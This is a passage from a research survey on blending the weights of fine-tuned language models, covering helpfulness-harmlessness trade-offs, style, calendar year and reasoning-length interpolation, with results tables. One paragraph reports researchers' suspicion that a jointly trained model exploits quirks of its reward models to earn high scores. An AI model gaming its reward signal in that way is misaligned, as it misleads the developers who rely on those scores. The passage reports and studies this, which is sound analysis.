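The unfiltered blend scored about 0.58 lower than VC-Soup on both values, which Xu and colleagues describe as a failure of naive merging. Even though the values conflict strongly, the unfiltered blend still did much better than the straight line between its endpoints, where the point with the same helpfulness has a harmlessness score of −1.87. The paper does not state the mixing weights for either blend, so the two may not be at the same λ.

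Much of the improvement came from filtering, before any blending. The filtered helpfulness model alone scored higher than the unfiltered blend on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Filtering also reduced the gap between the two endpoints to 21% of its original size in helpfulness and 16% in harmlessness. In another test, stricter filtering improved the trade-off curve but shortened it. Blending the filtered pair cannot produce a model as cautious as the original harmlessness model.

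With honesty as a third value, plain blending had a clearer failure.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B before DPO | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 |
| Plain blend of three models | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 |
| Joint training on all three values | 1.78 | 0.46 | 2.04 |
| VC-Soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 |

The plain blend was less harmless than the starting model, even though one of its three parent models had been trained specifically for harmlessness. The other two parents both scored below the starting model on harmlessness and seem to have outweighed the one trained for it. Joint training, which minimised a weighted sum of the three losses, scored higher than VC-Soup on harmlessness but lower on the other two values.

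### Realistic and aggressive traffic

In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested blends of more directly opposed goals in simulated driving. Developers of self-driving cars need traffic scenarios that are dangerous enough to expose faults but still plausible. The researchers took a pretrained model that predicts how vehicles move and fine-tuned one copy to drive realistically and another to cause collisions with the car under test.

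As in Bone Soup, the researchers trained each copy on a mixture of both goals, with one dominant. During training, they ranked every trajectory that stayed on the road above every one that left it, so no amount of aggression could outweigh leaving the road. They used the two goals only to rank the trajectories that stayed on it.

When the two copies' weights were blended, the rewards stayed close to or above a straight line between the rewards of the two copies. Collisions became steadily more frequent as the aggressive copy's share increased. In the examples that Nie and colleagues show, the other vehicle's path changes gradually across the blends, from keeping its lane to cutting in sharply or braking suddenly. Blending weights also gave more realistic traffic at each level of aggression than blending logits or averaging trajectories. In the captioning experiments of Rame and colleagues,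 however, averaging the two models' predictions worked better than averaging their weights, though it took twice as much compute to run.

The paper's tables give less clear evidence that the change was even. Attacks on a car replaying a recorded drive succeeded in 16% of cases at an aggression weight of 0, 50% at 0.5 and 76% at 1, a nearly linear increase. Attacks on a car with a trained driving policy succeeded in 11%, 14% and 28% of cases, so most of the increase came between 0.5 and 1. The description doesn't make clear whether the model at 0.5 was a blend or was trained separately. The full system also generates several trajectories and picks the one that best fits the user's chosen balance, so some of its fine control may come from that selection.

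### What a reward score leaves out

Although every trade-off curve in these studies averages over many prompts, the curves can still show that some blends do more than switch randomly between their parents' answers. If a blend's answers were each drawn at random from one parent or the other, its average rewards would lie exactly on the straight line between the parents' averages. The summarisers of Rame and colleagues and the unfiltered two-value blend in *VC-Soup* lie well above that line, so they must be producing answers in some other way.

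The blended models could be giving tempered answers, in the way that averaged logits can favour a compromise that neither parent prefers. They could also be sorting the prompts, helping fully with innocent requests and refusing dangerous ones. Each answer would then match one parent's, and both averages would still rise above the line. For helpfulness and harmlessness, sorting is arguably the better outcome, because partial help with a robbery benefits nobody. A third possibility is that averaging made the model slightly more competent in general, as it does for models with the same goal. A researcher would need to compare the blend's answer to each prompt with both parents' answers to find out which of these happened.

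In one such example from Xu and colleagues, the plain blend answered the question "How do I get away with robbing my neighbour?" with what looks like a page from a legal website, listing what a prosecutor must prove. The reply contained neither a refusal nor a plan. VC-Soup answered that taking the property would be a crime and that the user should talk to the neighbour or seek legal advice.

The scores also depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers directly, and it preferred VC-Soup to every baseline on every value. But its rankings of the baselines sometimes differed from those of the reward models. Joint training in particular could earn competitive reward scores and still lose most comparisons. The researchers suspect that joint training exploits quirks of the reward models. Blends could in principle inherit the same problem from their endpoints, since each endpoint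 was trained to score well with a judge.

A model's average behavior can also look intermediate when the model has learned two opposed policies. The model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) learned two such policies through ordinary fine-tuning. When it reasoned in English, it answered one set of questions correctly and refused another. When it reasoned in Chinese, it refused the first set. It continued to use both languages, so its overall refusal rate on the first set would look intermediate even though each response followed one policy. This case involved no weight interpolation, but it shows that one network can hold two opposed policies without merging them into a compromise.

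A reward model rates one answer at a time, so these scores can't show whether a blend's choices are consistent with one another. Neither *Rewarded soups* nor *VC-Soup* includes a test for this. A fairly simple test could present a blend with the same few options in every pairing and in several wordings, then count the contradictions. The endpoints and a model trained on the mixed reward would need the same test, since a blend's contradictions are evidence against blending only if these models have fewer.

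## Writing style and calendar year: scales whose middle can be checked

Reward scores can show whether a blend falls between the two models it was made from, but not what a model in the middle should look like. For writing style and calendar year, researchers can check this by training a separate model for a point between the two extremes and comparing the blend with it. Blends of styles came close to these separately trained models. Blends of years did about as well as a model trained on the right year in one experiment, but much worse in a harder one.

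### Film reviews from negative to positive

The two copies of GPT-2 Large that Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned on positive and negative film reviews form a simple scale, though without a reference model for its middle. Each blend wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, and a separate classifier estimated how likely each text was to be negative, neutral or positive. The sentiment score was

score = 0 × P(negative) + 0.5 × P(neutral) + 1 × P(positive)

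The average score rose smoothly from the negative endpoint to the positive one, and perplexity showed no barrier. But a clearly neutral text scores 0.5, and so does a text that the classifier rates as equally likely to be positive or negative.

The researchers compared two routes from negative to positive. With τ₋ and τ₊ for the task vectors of the negative and positive models, the usual blend is

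θ_base + (1−λ)τ₋ + λτ₊

The other route starts from the base and adds a multiple s of the difference:

θ_base + s(τ₊ − τ₋)

If s = λ − ½, the two routes are parallel and differ by ½(τ₋ + τ₊) at every point. That sum contains whatever the model learned in both training runs, such as how to write like a film reviewer. The results fit this reading. Sentiment scores were similar on both routes, but models on the first predicted real reviews better, while those on the second wrote text with lower perplexity and better grammar scores. Rofin and colleagues caution that the lower perplexity does not mean better writing, because they measured it with GPT-2 XL, a general model that assigns lower probability to review-style text.

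At the midpoint, the first route gives a model that writes film reviews with no strong leaning on average, and the second gives the base model. Both could score as neutral, so a middle score on one trait doesn't show that a blended model has kept what the models it was made from had in common.

### Five styles with reference models

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) ran a more thorough test in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, covering simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. For each style, they fine-tuned two adapters for Llama-2 7B on texts from opposite ends of the scale. For simplicity, they trained one adapter on stories in very plain language and the other on chapters of novels. They averaged the adapters' products BA, so the blends contain no cross terms.

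Each blend continued 1,000 story prompts three times, and a classifier estimated the probability that each text had a given style, for example that it was polite rather than impolite. The average score rose smoothly with λ for every style. The rise looked linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, but for sentiment and humour it flattened near both endpoints, much like the S-shaped curve that results when log-odds change at a constant rate.

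For comparison, the researchers trained reference models on mixed data, with a share λ of the texts from one end of the scale and the rest from the other. They also tested two ways of combining logits, one using the fine-tuned models and the other using the base model prompted for opposite styles. They rescaled both so that the ends of the scale matched. The table gives the average gap between each method's score and the reference models' score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

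| Style | Blended weights | Logits of fine-tuned models | Logits of prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.036 | 0.066 | 0.075 |
| Politeness | 0.041 | 0.132 | 0.177 |
| Formality | 0.006 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| Simplicity | 0.066 | 0.161 | 0.143 |
| Humour | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.276 |
| Average | 0.051 | 0.109 | 0.152 |

Blending weights came closest for every style except humour. With Llama-2 13B, its lead over the fine-tuned models' logits almost disappeared (0.053 against 0.058). The text showed no sign of breakdown. Average perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 4.95 for the blends and 5.04 for the reference models, and the blends' variety of wording was close to that of the endpoints or between the two.

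Prompting for intermediate values worked much less well, at least with Llama-2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. When the researchers asked it for stories with a given score between 0 and 1, the measured score rose only slightly as the requested score increased.

The close match with the reference models is good evidence that blending can replace training on mixed data, but weaker evidence of a graded blend. The politeness data came only from the most and least polite texts, so the reference model for the midpoint had no moderately polite examples in its training data. It could have matched that data by being very polite half the time and rude the other half. The classifier also learned from the two extremes, so its score measures how confidently it assigns a text to one side, which is not quite the same as how polite the text is.

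### Several styles at once

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also combined styles. If w_i is the share of style i, and the shares add up to one, the combined model is

θ = θ_base + Σ w_i [ (1−λ_i)τ₋ᵢ + λ_iτ₊ᵢ ]

When five styles are mixed in equal shares, each contributes a fifth of its usual weight change. Changing λ_i therefore has less effect than it would in a blend for style i alone, and this smaller effect appeared in the measured scores.

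Most styles hardly affected one another, probably because their adapters' weight changes were nearly at right angles. The clearest exceptions appeared in mixtures of the humorous, formal and simple models. Humour scores were high near the humorous model but also near a model trained for one of the other styles, and formality scores showed the same pattern. This interference mattered only when the other style's share exceeded roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The most neutral texts came from mixtures of all three models.

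Better merging might remove some of these links, but others may be inherent in the styles. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis suggest that more polite text might always be more formal. Someone blending a cautious model into a bold one could similarly end up with a more formal model, even if it is exactly as cautious as intended.

### The years between two models

Calendar years provide an independent definition of the middle. Journalists wrote news in 2014, so a developer can fine-tune a model on it without using models from 2012 or 2016 or deciding what a halfway position would be.

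Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) used this to test blends of T5, a text model from 2019, in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned copies of T5 on single years of data to predict news text, summarise news or identify political affiliation. The news covered 2012 to 2016 and the political data 2015 to 2020. They then blended the first year's model with the last year's and tested the result on the years between. The table gives averages over those years for the version with 3 billion weights. Higher is better for F1, a measure of classification accuracy, and for ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. Lower is better for perplexity.

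| Model | Political affiliation (F1) | News summaries (ROUGE-L) | News text (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.689 | 38.56 | 13.92 |
| Last year | 0.697 | 35.09 | 13.84 |
| Equal blend | 0.777 | 38.86 | 13.77 |
| Best blend for each year | 0.794 | 40.11 | 13.75 |
| Trained on the right year | 0.834 | 42.36 | 13.65 |

On political affiliation, the equal blend scored nearly eight points higher than the better endpoint. This closed 58% of the gap between that endpoint and a model trained on the right year, leaving the blend almost six points short. The blend closed 37% of the gap on news text and only 8% on summaries. Choosing the best λ for each year raised these figures to 71%, 47% and 41%, but Nylund and colleagues chose it using the test results themselves, so the higher figures are upper limits.

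The gain on political affiliation rules out a simple mixture of behaviours. If the blend had copied one endpoint or the other at random for each answer, its score would have stayed near 0.69. The best λ also tracked the year, with more weight on the 2012 model for 2013 and more on the 2016 model for 2015.

### Is the blend really from the middle year?

That pattern doesn't quite prove that the blend has acquired the language of the middle years. Averaging models fine-tuned for the same task can improve accuracy regardless of when their data were written, as model soups do. Suppose averaging adds a bonus of 32λ(1−λ) points in every year, or 8 points at the midpoint. If the first model scores 74 on an early year and the last model scores 66, the blend scores

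74(1−λ) + 66λ + 32λ(1−λ)

This is highest at λ = 0.375, closer to the first model. The best λ would shift with the year even though the bonus had nothing to do with dates, and the gain over the better endpoint would be largest in the middle years, as Nylund and colleagues found. Averaging two models trained on the same year would show how large any such bonus is, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

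Another of its experiments is evidence against the idea that averaging improves performance on every year. The researchers averaged the models for all the years, using the smallest version of T5, and tested the result on each year. It scored 0.608 on political affiliation, compared with 0.710 for the best single-year model and 0.785 for a model trained on all the years together. The average also did worse than the best single-year model on both news tasks. This isn't conclusive, because averaging more models can fail for other reasons, but it does show that an averaged model can do well on a year between those its component models were trained on without doing well on every year.

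Task vectors from nearby years pointed in more similar directions, and the similarity between two years' vectors predicted fairly well how a model fine-tuned on one year would perform on data from the other. The correlations ranged from about 0.63 to 0.87 in absolute value, depending on the task and model size.

Nylund and colleagues repeated the news-text experiment with months, blending each year's January and December models. Blending improved performance on the months in between. Early months needed more of the January model, late months needed more of the December model, and the middle months did best with an even split. Months don't form a perfectly straight scale, because models also did slightly better on the same month in other years than on different months, but this seasonal effect was small. Compared with the average for a given month, perplexity was 4.36% lower for the model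 trained on that month, 0.04% higher for models trained on the same month in other years, and 0.77% higher for models trained on a different month of a different year.

### A yearly series of scientific models

Dong, Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series*, tested whether blends get worse as the gap between the endpoints widens, as one might expect. They used AnnualBERT, a series of small language models. They trained the first on scientific papers posted up to 2008, then continued training it on one more year of papers at a time until 2020, saving a model after each year. They averaged pairs of models equally distant from 2014, from 2013 and 2015 out to 2008 and 2020, and compared the blends with the real 2014 model.

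The researchers tested each blend on identifying a paper's broad field, its subfield, and whether it crossed fields. All six blends performed about as well as the real model. The shortfall tended to grow with the number of years between the endpoints, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the 2008 model with random weights of the same mean and variance, the blend did significantly worse on all three tasks, with an F1 score of 0.07 on subfields.

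The shortfall can be expected to grow as the endpoints move further apart in time. In a two-dimensional summary of the weights, the yearly models lay along a smooth, roughly quadratic curve, and a straight line between two points on such a curve departs from it in the middle. On a parabola, the midpoint between the models d years before and after 2014 misses the 2014 model by a distance proportional to d², so the distance would be 36 times as large for endpoints six years away as for endpoints one year away.

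This is an easier test than the T5 experiments in two ways. The later endpoint was developed from the 2014 model, whereas Nylund and colleagues fine-tuned every year separately. Dong and colleagues also trained a new classifier on each blend's internal features before scoring it. The result shows that the features remained useful, but the new classifier could compensate for differences between how the blend and the real 2014 model represent papers.

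### Finding documents from the right year

Search models offer another way to check a blend's date. In *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of the document retriever Contriever to prefer Wikipedia text from 2018 and another to prefer text from 2021. They blended the two and tested them on questions from 2018 to 2021. Some questions stated a date and others implied one, as in "Who is the current president?"

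The table gives the quality of the top five results on a scale from 0 to 100. Here λ is the share of the 2021 retriever.

| Questions | 2018 retriever | 2021 retriever | Best blend | Untuned base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, date stated | 30.8 | 19.8 | 33.9 (λ = 0.2) | 29.7 |
| 2020, date stated | 21.7 | 24.6 | 32.6 (λ = 0.4) | 31.3 |
| 2019, date implicit | 30.8 | 28.3 | 34.7 (λ = 0.4) | 31.0 |
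| 2020, date implicit | 22.1 | 29.8 | 33.1 (λ = 0.7) | 31.0 |

The best blends beat both endpoints on all four sets of questions. If equal steps in λ matched equal steps in time, the best λ would be about 0.33 for 2019 and 0.67 for 2020. The best values for questions with implicit dates were close to these.

Compared with the untuned base, the best blends gained only 1.4 to 4.3 points (last column). Training a retriever to prefer 2018 or 2021 often made it worse on the years between, and part of the benefit of blending was undoing that damage. In a similar experiment with January and December 2023, the base scored 33.0 on June questions with stated dates, slightly more than any of the blends.

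The dates of the documents that the blends retrieved are more direct evidence. As λ increased, these dates shifted from 2018 through 2019 and 2020 towards 2021. A retriever that alternated between behaving like each of its parent models would have returned more documents from 2018 and 2021 and fewer from the years between.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blends match or beat retrievers trained directly on the middle period. But for the yearly questions, the scores they compare are averages over 2018 and 2021, the two endpoint years. Kim and colleagues also don't report a retriever trained on 2019 or 2020, so this experiment lacks the independent check on the middle that Nylund and colleagues had.

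### Beyond the endpoints

The formula for a blend also accepts values of λ outside the range from 0 to 1. At λ = 1.5, it gives

θ(1.5) = θ₁ + 0.5(θ₁ − θ₀)

which continues past the second endpoint by half the distance between the two. Rofin and colleagues found that texts became even more positive beyond the positive model, while perplexity and grammar at first remained stable. For the five styles, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that scores changed smoothly from about λ = −1 to λ = 2. Further out, perplexity rose sharply, wording became less varied and the style scores turned erratic.

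The error bound for averaged logits suggests why. It includes the factor |λ(1−λ)|/2, which is at most 1/8 between the endpoints but rises to 1 at λ = 2 and 3 at λ = 3. With the same curvature, the bound is therefore 8 times as large at λ = 2 as at the midpoint, and 24 times as large at λ = 3.

With dates, going past the last endpoint would mean updating a model to a year for which it has no training examples. Nylund and colleagues tried this with models for specific tasks. To move a 2012 summariser to 2016, for example, they used models that had learned only to predict news text from each year:

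θ = θ_base + aτ(summaries, 2012) + bτ(news text, 2016) − cτ(news text, 2012)

The best combinations of a, b and c improved on the old model, and the improvement grew as the target year became more distant. But changing a alone, which adds no information about later years, also helped on many tasks. Some of the gain must therefore come from rescaling the original task vector.

Kim and colleagues face a similar problem. They added half the difference between their 2022 and 2021 retrievers to half the 2018 task vector. On questions from December 2023, the result scored 30.0, compared with 27.8 for the 2022 retriever and 42.5 for one trained on 2023 data. But halving the 2018 task vector also moves the model back towards the base, which scored at least 40 on the December questions in their main experiment, so the gain could have come from removing old training as much as from predicting new language.

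Extrapolation is also unreliable when researchers change a model's internal activity instead of its weights. *TARDIS* (2025) reports that interpolated shifts helped on the years between two periods, while extrapolated shifts sometimes beat those made for the exact year but occasionally collapsed. For adapting to the future, *Temporal Generalization* (2025) finds that simply using the most recent model on its own is often surprisingly competitive.

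### How much style and date resemble values

Style and date are favourable cases for blending because both are matters of degree, and fine-tuning on one extreme does not rule out text from the middle. A model fine-tuned on rude text can still give moderately polite sentences a reasonable probability, and a model fine-tuned on 2012 news can still produce the vocabulary of 2014. Averaging the logits therefore need not suppress intermediate text. The pretrained base was usually trained on text from the whole range, so a blend can also draw on what the base already learned.

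Some values also come in degrees, such as flattery and sycophancy, and researchers have found directions in weight space for sycophancy. Other values involve a choice between two actions. An adviser can be more or less blunt about a lease, but the client either signs or doesn't. If one model has learned always to recommend signing and the other never to, both may assign very low probability to every answer in between.

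Values also lack the outside standard that dates provide. A model's guess about a tweet from 2017 is right or wrong, so a better blend scores higher. No such standard exists for the right amount of flattery, but an experimenter could create a reference by asking people to write tempered answers, such as "a charming idea, though the rent looks steep", and fine-tuning a model on them. That model would serve the same purpose as the model trained on 2014 news. Training on equal numbers of blunt and flattering answers would be a poorer substitute, because a model can fit that mixture by being blunt half the time and flattering the other half.

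## From direct answers to long reasoning: a sudden switch between two working models

A reasoning model writes out a long deliberation before it answers, while an ordinary chat model starts on the answer at once. Several groups have blended the two kinds, hoping for a model that reasons less and so costs less to run. They found that the blends switch from direct answers to explicit reasoning within a narrow range of λ, although both endpoints and most of the blends work well.

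### Two versions of Qwen3

Most of these experiments use Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first Qwen3 models could either answer directly or reason first. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that they reason between an opening and a closing tag, and that a user can turn this off with a setting that inserts an empty pair of tags. Alibaba later released separate versions, an Instruct model that answers directly and a Thinking model that always reasons first. Both come in two sizes, one with 4 billion weights and one with 30 billion, and the larger uses about 3 billion of its weights for any one token. Below, λ is the reasoning model's share in the interpolation.

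The Instruct model "answers directly" only in that it has no separate deliberation. Its visible answers to hard maths problems average about 15,000 tokens.

The developers of Kimi k1.5 had already averaged a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model in early 2025, before these experiments. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the result used far fewer tokens with little loss of performance. That was a single blend at λ = 0.5, so it doesn't show what happens at other values of λ.

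### The switch

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, tested blends along the whole line between the two models. They used AIME'25 (difficult competition maths problems), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and IFEval (about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check). Each blend had 64 attempts at every AIME problem and 8 at everything else. An answer counts as explicit reasoning if it contains the tag that closes the reasoning section. These are the results for the 4-billion-weight pair.

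| λ | Explicit reasoning, AIME'25 | Accuracy, AIME'25 | Tokens, AIME'25 | Accuracy, IFEval | Tokens, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 83.5% | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 79.7% | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 70.2% | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 68.8% | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 85.9% | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 86.9% | 1,556 |
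| 1 (Thinking) | 99.9% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 86.6% | 2,091 |

Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, the blends almost never produce the closing tag, although their answers to many prompts get longer. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the share of answers with explicit reasoning jumps from almost none to all. Above 0.6, every answer contains reasoning, and raising λ mainly changes its length. The blend at 0.8 matches the Thinking model on maths while using 23% fewer tokens.

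The larger pair switches later. On AIME'25, its share of explicit reasoning is 0% at λ = 0.5, 1.5% at 0.55, 48.1% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.8. In a third pair, built on Llama-3.1-8B, the switch happens between 0.4 and 0.8. *OckBench* (2025), by another group, interpolated the 4-billion-weight pair and also warns that an equal blend often lands in an "unstable transition zone". It uses λ = 0.6 instead.

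The turning point depends on the prompt as well as the models. At λ = 0.6, the larger blend reasons explicitly in 90.1% of its answers to the science questions but in only 48.1% of its answers to AIME'25. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, tested the smaller pair on five sets of maths problems. At λ = 0.5, the blend reasoned explicitly in 83% of answers for school arithmetic, and in 50% and 54% for two years of AIME. Near the switch, the blend reasons explicitly more often on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the reverse of what a user would want.

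### Deliberation without the closing tag

The one clear failure is in the IFEval column. Both endpoints follow instructions well, at 83.5% and 86.6%, but the equal blend scores only 68.8%. At λ = 0.6, accuracy is back to 85.9%.

One of the example responses in Wu and colleagues' paper suggests a cause. The prompt asks whether the model considers itself smart and tells it to reply with one of three fixed phrases. The Instruct model gives only the phrase. The Thinking model deliberates, writes the closing tag and then gives the phrase. The blend at λ = 0.4 deliberates in much the same words as the Thinking model, but it writes a special marker meant for calling software tools in place of the closing tag, then gives the correct phrase.

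This response contains no reasoning by the closing-tag measure. A checking program that uses the tag to find the answer would treat the whole deliberation as part of the answer, and so mark the instruction as not followed. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that limit the length of the answer. That fits this account, since an answer that included the deliberation would exceed most limits.

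The token counts also support this. At λ = 0.4, IFEval responses average 6,492 tokens, three times the Thinking model's average, but only 1.6% of them contain the tag. The blend evidently already writes at length but rarely marks where the deliberation ends. Six merges of the same two models by more elaborate methods show a similar pattern. As the share of responses with the tag rises from 7.6% to 76.5%, IFEval accuracy rises almost in step, from 39.0% to 76.3%.

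Sampling settings do not explain the failure. The λ = 0.4 blend's accuracy on IFEval stayed between 69.7% and 71.3% when the researchers varied the randomness of token sampling.

*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in creative writing. Scores fell at some mixing weights, but readers found no real loss of writing quality, only inconsistent formatting that mixed direct and reasoning styles. Some blends also left stray reasoning tags in their output. This problem is common enough that *RAIN-Merging* (2026), a method for merging reasoning models with instruction-following ones, adds constraints to preserve the tags.

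The dip in instruction following is a partial breakdown that does not extend to maths or science. At λ = 0.5, accuracy on AIME'25 is within about a point of the straight-line expectation, and accuracy on the science questions is 11 points above it. A developer who tested the blend only on maths and science would have no reason to suspect that it ignores instructions a third of the time. In the larger pair, the dip is much smaller, from 83.4% for the Instruct model to 78.8% at λ = 0.6.

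### What the 59.6% consists of

Each response either contains the closing tag or lacks it, so a share of 59.6% reflects a mixture of these two behaviours. The split could depend on the prompt or be random.

The IFEval results suggest that the equal blend (λ = 0.5) can succeed on a prompt in one attempt and fail in the next by chance. On average, 68.8% of its attempts succeed, but at least one of eight attempts succeeds on 93.0% of the prompts. If the blend consistently handled one group of prompts well and another badly, those two figures would be nearly equal. The gap is 24 points, compared with 6 and 8 points for the endpoints.

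The blend's answers are not simply a mix of typical answers from the two endpoint models, though. If the blend gave a typical Thinking answer whenever it produced the tag and a typical Instruct answer otherwise, its averages would be the endpoints' averages weighted by the share of answers with and without the tag.

| Test | Accuracy if copying | Actual accuracy | Tokens if copying | Actual tokens |
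|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 19,700 | 11,189 |
| IFEval | 85.7% | 68.8% | 1,800 | 2,932 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% | 64.5% | 6,200 | 7,548 |

The midpoint blend mixes its parents' two formats at random, but the text inside those formats differs from what either parent would write. None of the tests fits a random mix of the parents' own responses. On AIME'25, the blend's responses are shorter on average than either parent's. On the science questions, its accuracy is almost as high as the Thinking model's, even though a third of its answers lack the tag.

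After the switch, from λ = 0.6 to λ = 1, every answer to AIME'25 contains a deliberation, and its length grows from about 12,700 to 22,800 tokens. So although the model starts marking off a deliberation suddenly, the length of that deliberation is closer to a graded blend.

### A decision in the first few tokens

In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on solutions that contained no reasoning, only an empty deliberation followed by the answer. They then blended each fine-tuned model with its original.

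When a fine-tuned model skipped its reasoning, it wrote the closing tag immediately and never went back to deliberating, so the researchers could measure how often a blend reasoned by generating only the first few tokens of each response. This rate only fell or stayed level as they moved towards the fine-tuned model, so they could find the last blend that still reasoned on every calibration prompt.

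Such blends can be better than both parents. One of the four models, OpenThinker, passed 56.9% of tests on programming tasks in the language Rust. Fine-tuning raised this to 57.3% but stopped the model from reasoning on those tasks. The selected blend still reasoned on 98.6% of them and passed 60.7%. It averaged 46.0 on three unrelated tests, close to the original's 45.4, whereas the fine-tuned model dropped to 32.9. A habit that switches suddenly can thus survive almost intact while the blend gains part of what the other parent learned. This is convenient for a developer who wants to keep the habit, provided that the blend stays on the side of the switch where the habit persists.

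### Gradual internals and abrupt output

Yang and colleagues describe the same line very differently. They recorded the blends' internal activity at the reasoning tag for 50 maths problems and found the direction in which it varied most. Position along that direction correlated with λ at r = 0.974, so the internal state moved steadily from one endpoint to the other. They conclude that interpolation produces a gradual transition in the internal representations rather than "discrete jumps".

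Yet their own results for the smaller Qwen3 pair show the switch. On all five maths tests, the share of answers with explicit reasoning is 0% at λ = 0.3, between 50% and 83% at λ = 0.5, and at least 98% at λ = 0.7.

The two findings are compatible, because a steady change in log-odds gives an abrupt change in percentages. As a rough check, in the figures from Wu and colleagues, the log-odds of explicit reasoning on AIME'25 rise from −4.3 at λ = 0.4 to +0.4 at λ = 0.5. If they keep rising at that rate, the share at λ = 0.6 should be 99.3%, and the measured share was 100%. The same calculation gives 99.7% for IFEval and 98.9% for the science questions, where the measured shares were 99.6% and 99.7%. At this rate, the rise from 10% to 90% takes less than a tenth of the line between the two models.

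There are only three tests with three points each, and the shares are averages over prompts that may switch at different values of λ. A better check would directly record the probability of the relevant tokens at many values of λ, one prompt at a time. But the published percentages can be explained without a sudden reorganisation inside the network.

The correlation is also weaker evidence of steadiness than it sounds. A quantity that stayed at 0 for the first half of the line and then jumped to 1 would still correlate with λ at about 0.87, and a moderately steep S-shaped curve would reach 0.96. Yang and colleagues add a proof that the internal state changes continuously. It shows that for some constant C,

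‖h(λ) − h(λ′)‖ ≤ C · |λ − λ′|

where h is the activity in the last layer. The constant C multiplies together how much each successive layer can amplify a difference, so in a deep network it may be enormous. A state that changed completely between λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.51 would satisfy the inequality with a large enough C. The result applies equally to pairs of models whose blends are useless.

### Reasoning traces that shorten smoothly

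Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, make the strongest case for a smooth range. They wanted reasoning traces of many lengths for training small models, so they blended QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also blended a pair of 14-billion-weight models. Here λ is again the reasoning model's share, although the paper counts it in the opposite direction. The results are for MATH-500, which contains competition problems easier than those in AIME.

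| λ | Tokens, 32B pair | Accuracy, 32B pair | Tokens, 14B pair | Accuracy, 14B pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 516 | 84.5% | 532 | 81.5% |
| 0.2 | 575 | 85.3% | 564 | 81.2% |
| 0.4 | 612 | 87.9% | 722 | 87.1% |
| 0.6 | 1,192 | 91.5% | 1,281 | 84.5% |
| 0.8 | 2,141 | 92.9% | 1,940 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 3,133 | 90.2% | 2,617 | 91.5% |

Length rises at every step, with no sudden jump to the reasoning model's level, but the rise is very uneven. In the 32B pair, less than 4% of the increase comes in the first 40% of the line between the two models.

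The sample answers suggest why. On a problem about bacteria that double every three minutes, the blends at λ = 0.6 and above begin by talking the problem through ("Okay, let's see") and check their own work. Those at 0.4 and below state the task formally, then proceed in numbered steps. No blend lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and from 0.6 upward the deliberation gets longer as λ grows. This is one problem with one sample per blend, but the pattern matches what happened with Qwen3.

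Lan, Hu and colleagues also compared the traces by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Traces from neighbouring blends were more alike than traces from distant ones, which they take as evidence of a gradual transition. But the averages would look the same if the share of answers in the reasoning style simply grew from one blend to the next.

The intermediate blends were still useful for training. A small student model trained on traces from an intermediate blend usually did better than one trained on traces from either endpoint.

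### Which layers carry the habit

Wu and colleagues also looked for where in the model the switch occurs. They used the λ = 0.8 blend in only some of the 36 layers and kept the Instruct model's weights in the rest.

| Layers blended | Explicit reasoning, AIME'25 | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct) | 0% | 46.6% | 15,097 |
| First third | 0% | 42.5% | 32,151 |
| Middle third | 10.6% | 54.7% | 20,679 |
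| Last third | 31.2% | 51.4% | 14,987 |
| First two thirds | 48.1% | 59.1% | 18,044 |
| Last two thirds | 100% | 69.5% | 13,159 |
| All | 99.95% | 80.5% | 17,574 |

Blending the middle and last thirds together produces explicit reasoning every time, while blending the middle third alone produces it only 11% of the time and the last third alone 31%. This is what we would expect if each third raised the log-odds of explicit reasoning, but not enough on its own. Blending only the first third lowers accuracy below the Instruct model's and makes the answers more than twice as long.

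*QA-Merging* (2026) compares the internal activity of long- and short-reasoning models and likewise traces most of the difference between them to a small group of middle-to-late layers. The type of layer also matters. When Wu and colleagues left the feed-forward parts of the network unblended, explicit reasoning fell to 0.7%. Leaving the attention parts unblended hardly affected explicit reasoning but lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 71.5%, so a blended model can evidently reason explicitly without reasoning as well.

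### Far apart, yet still connected

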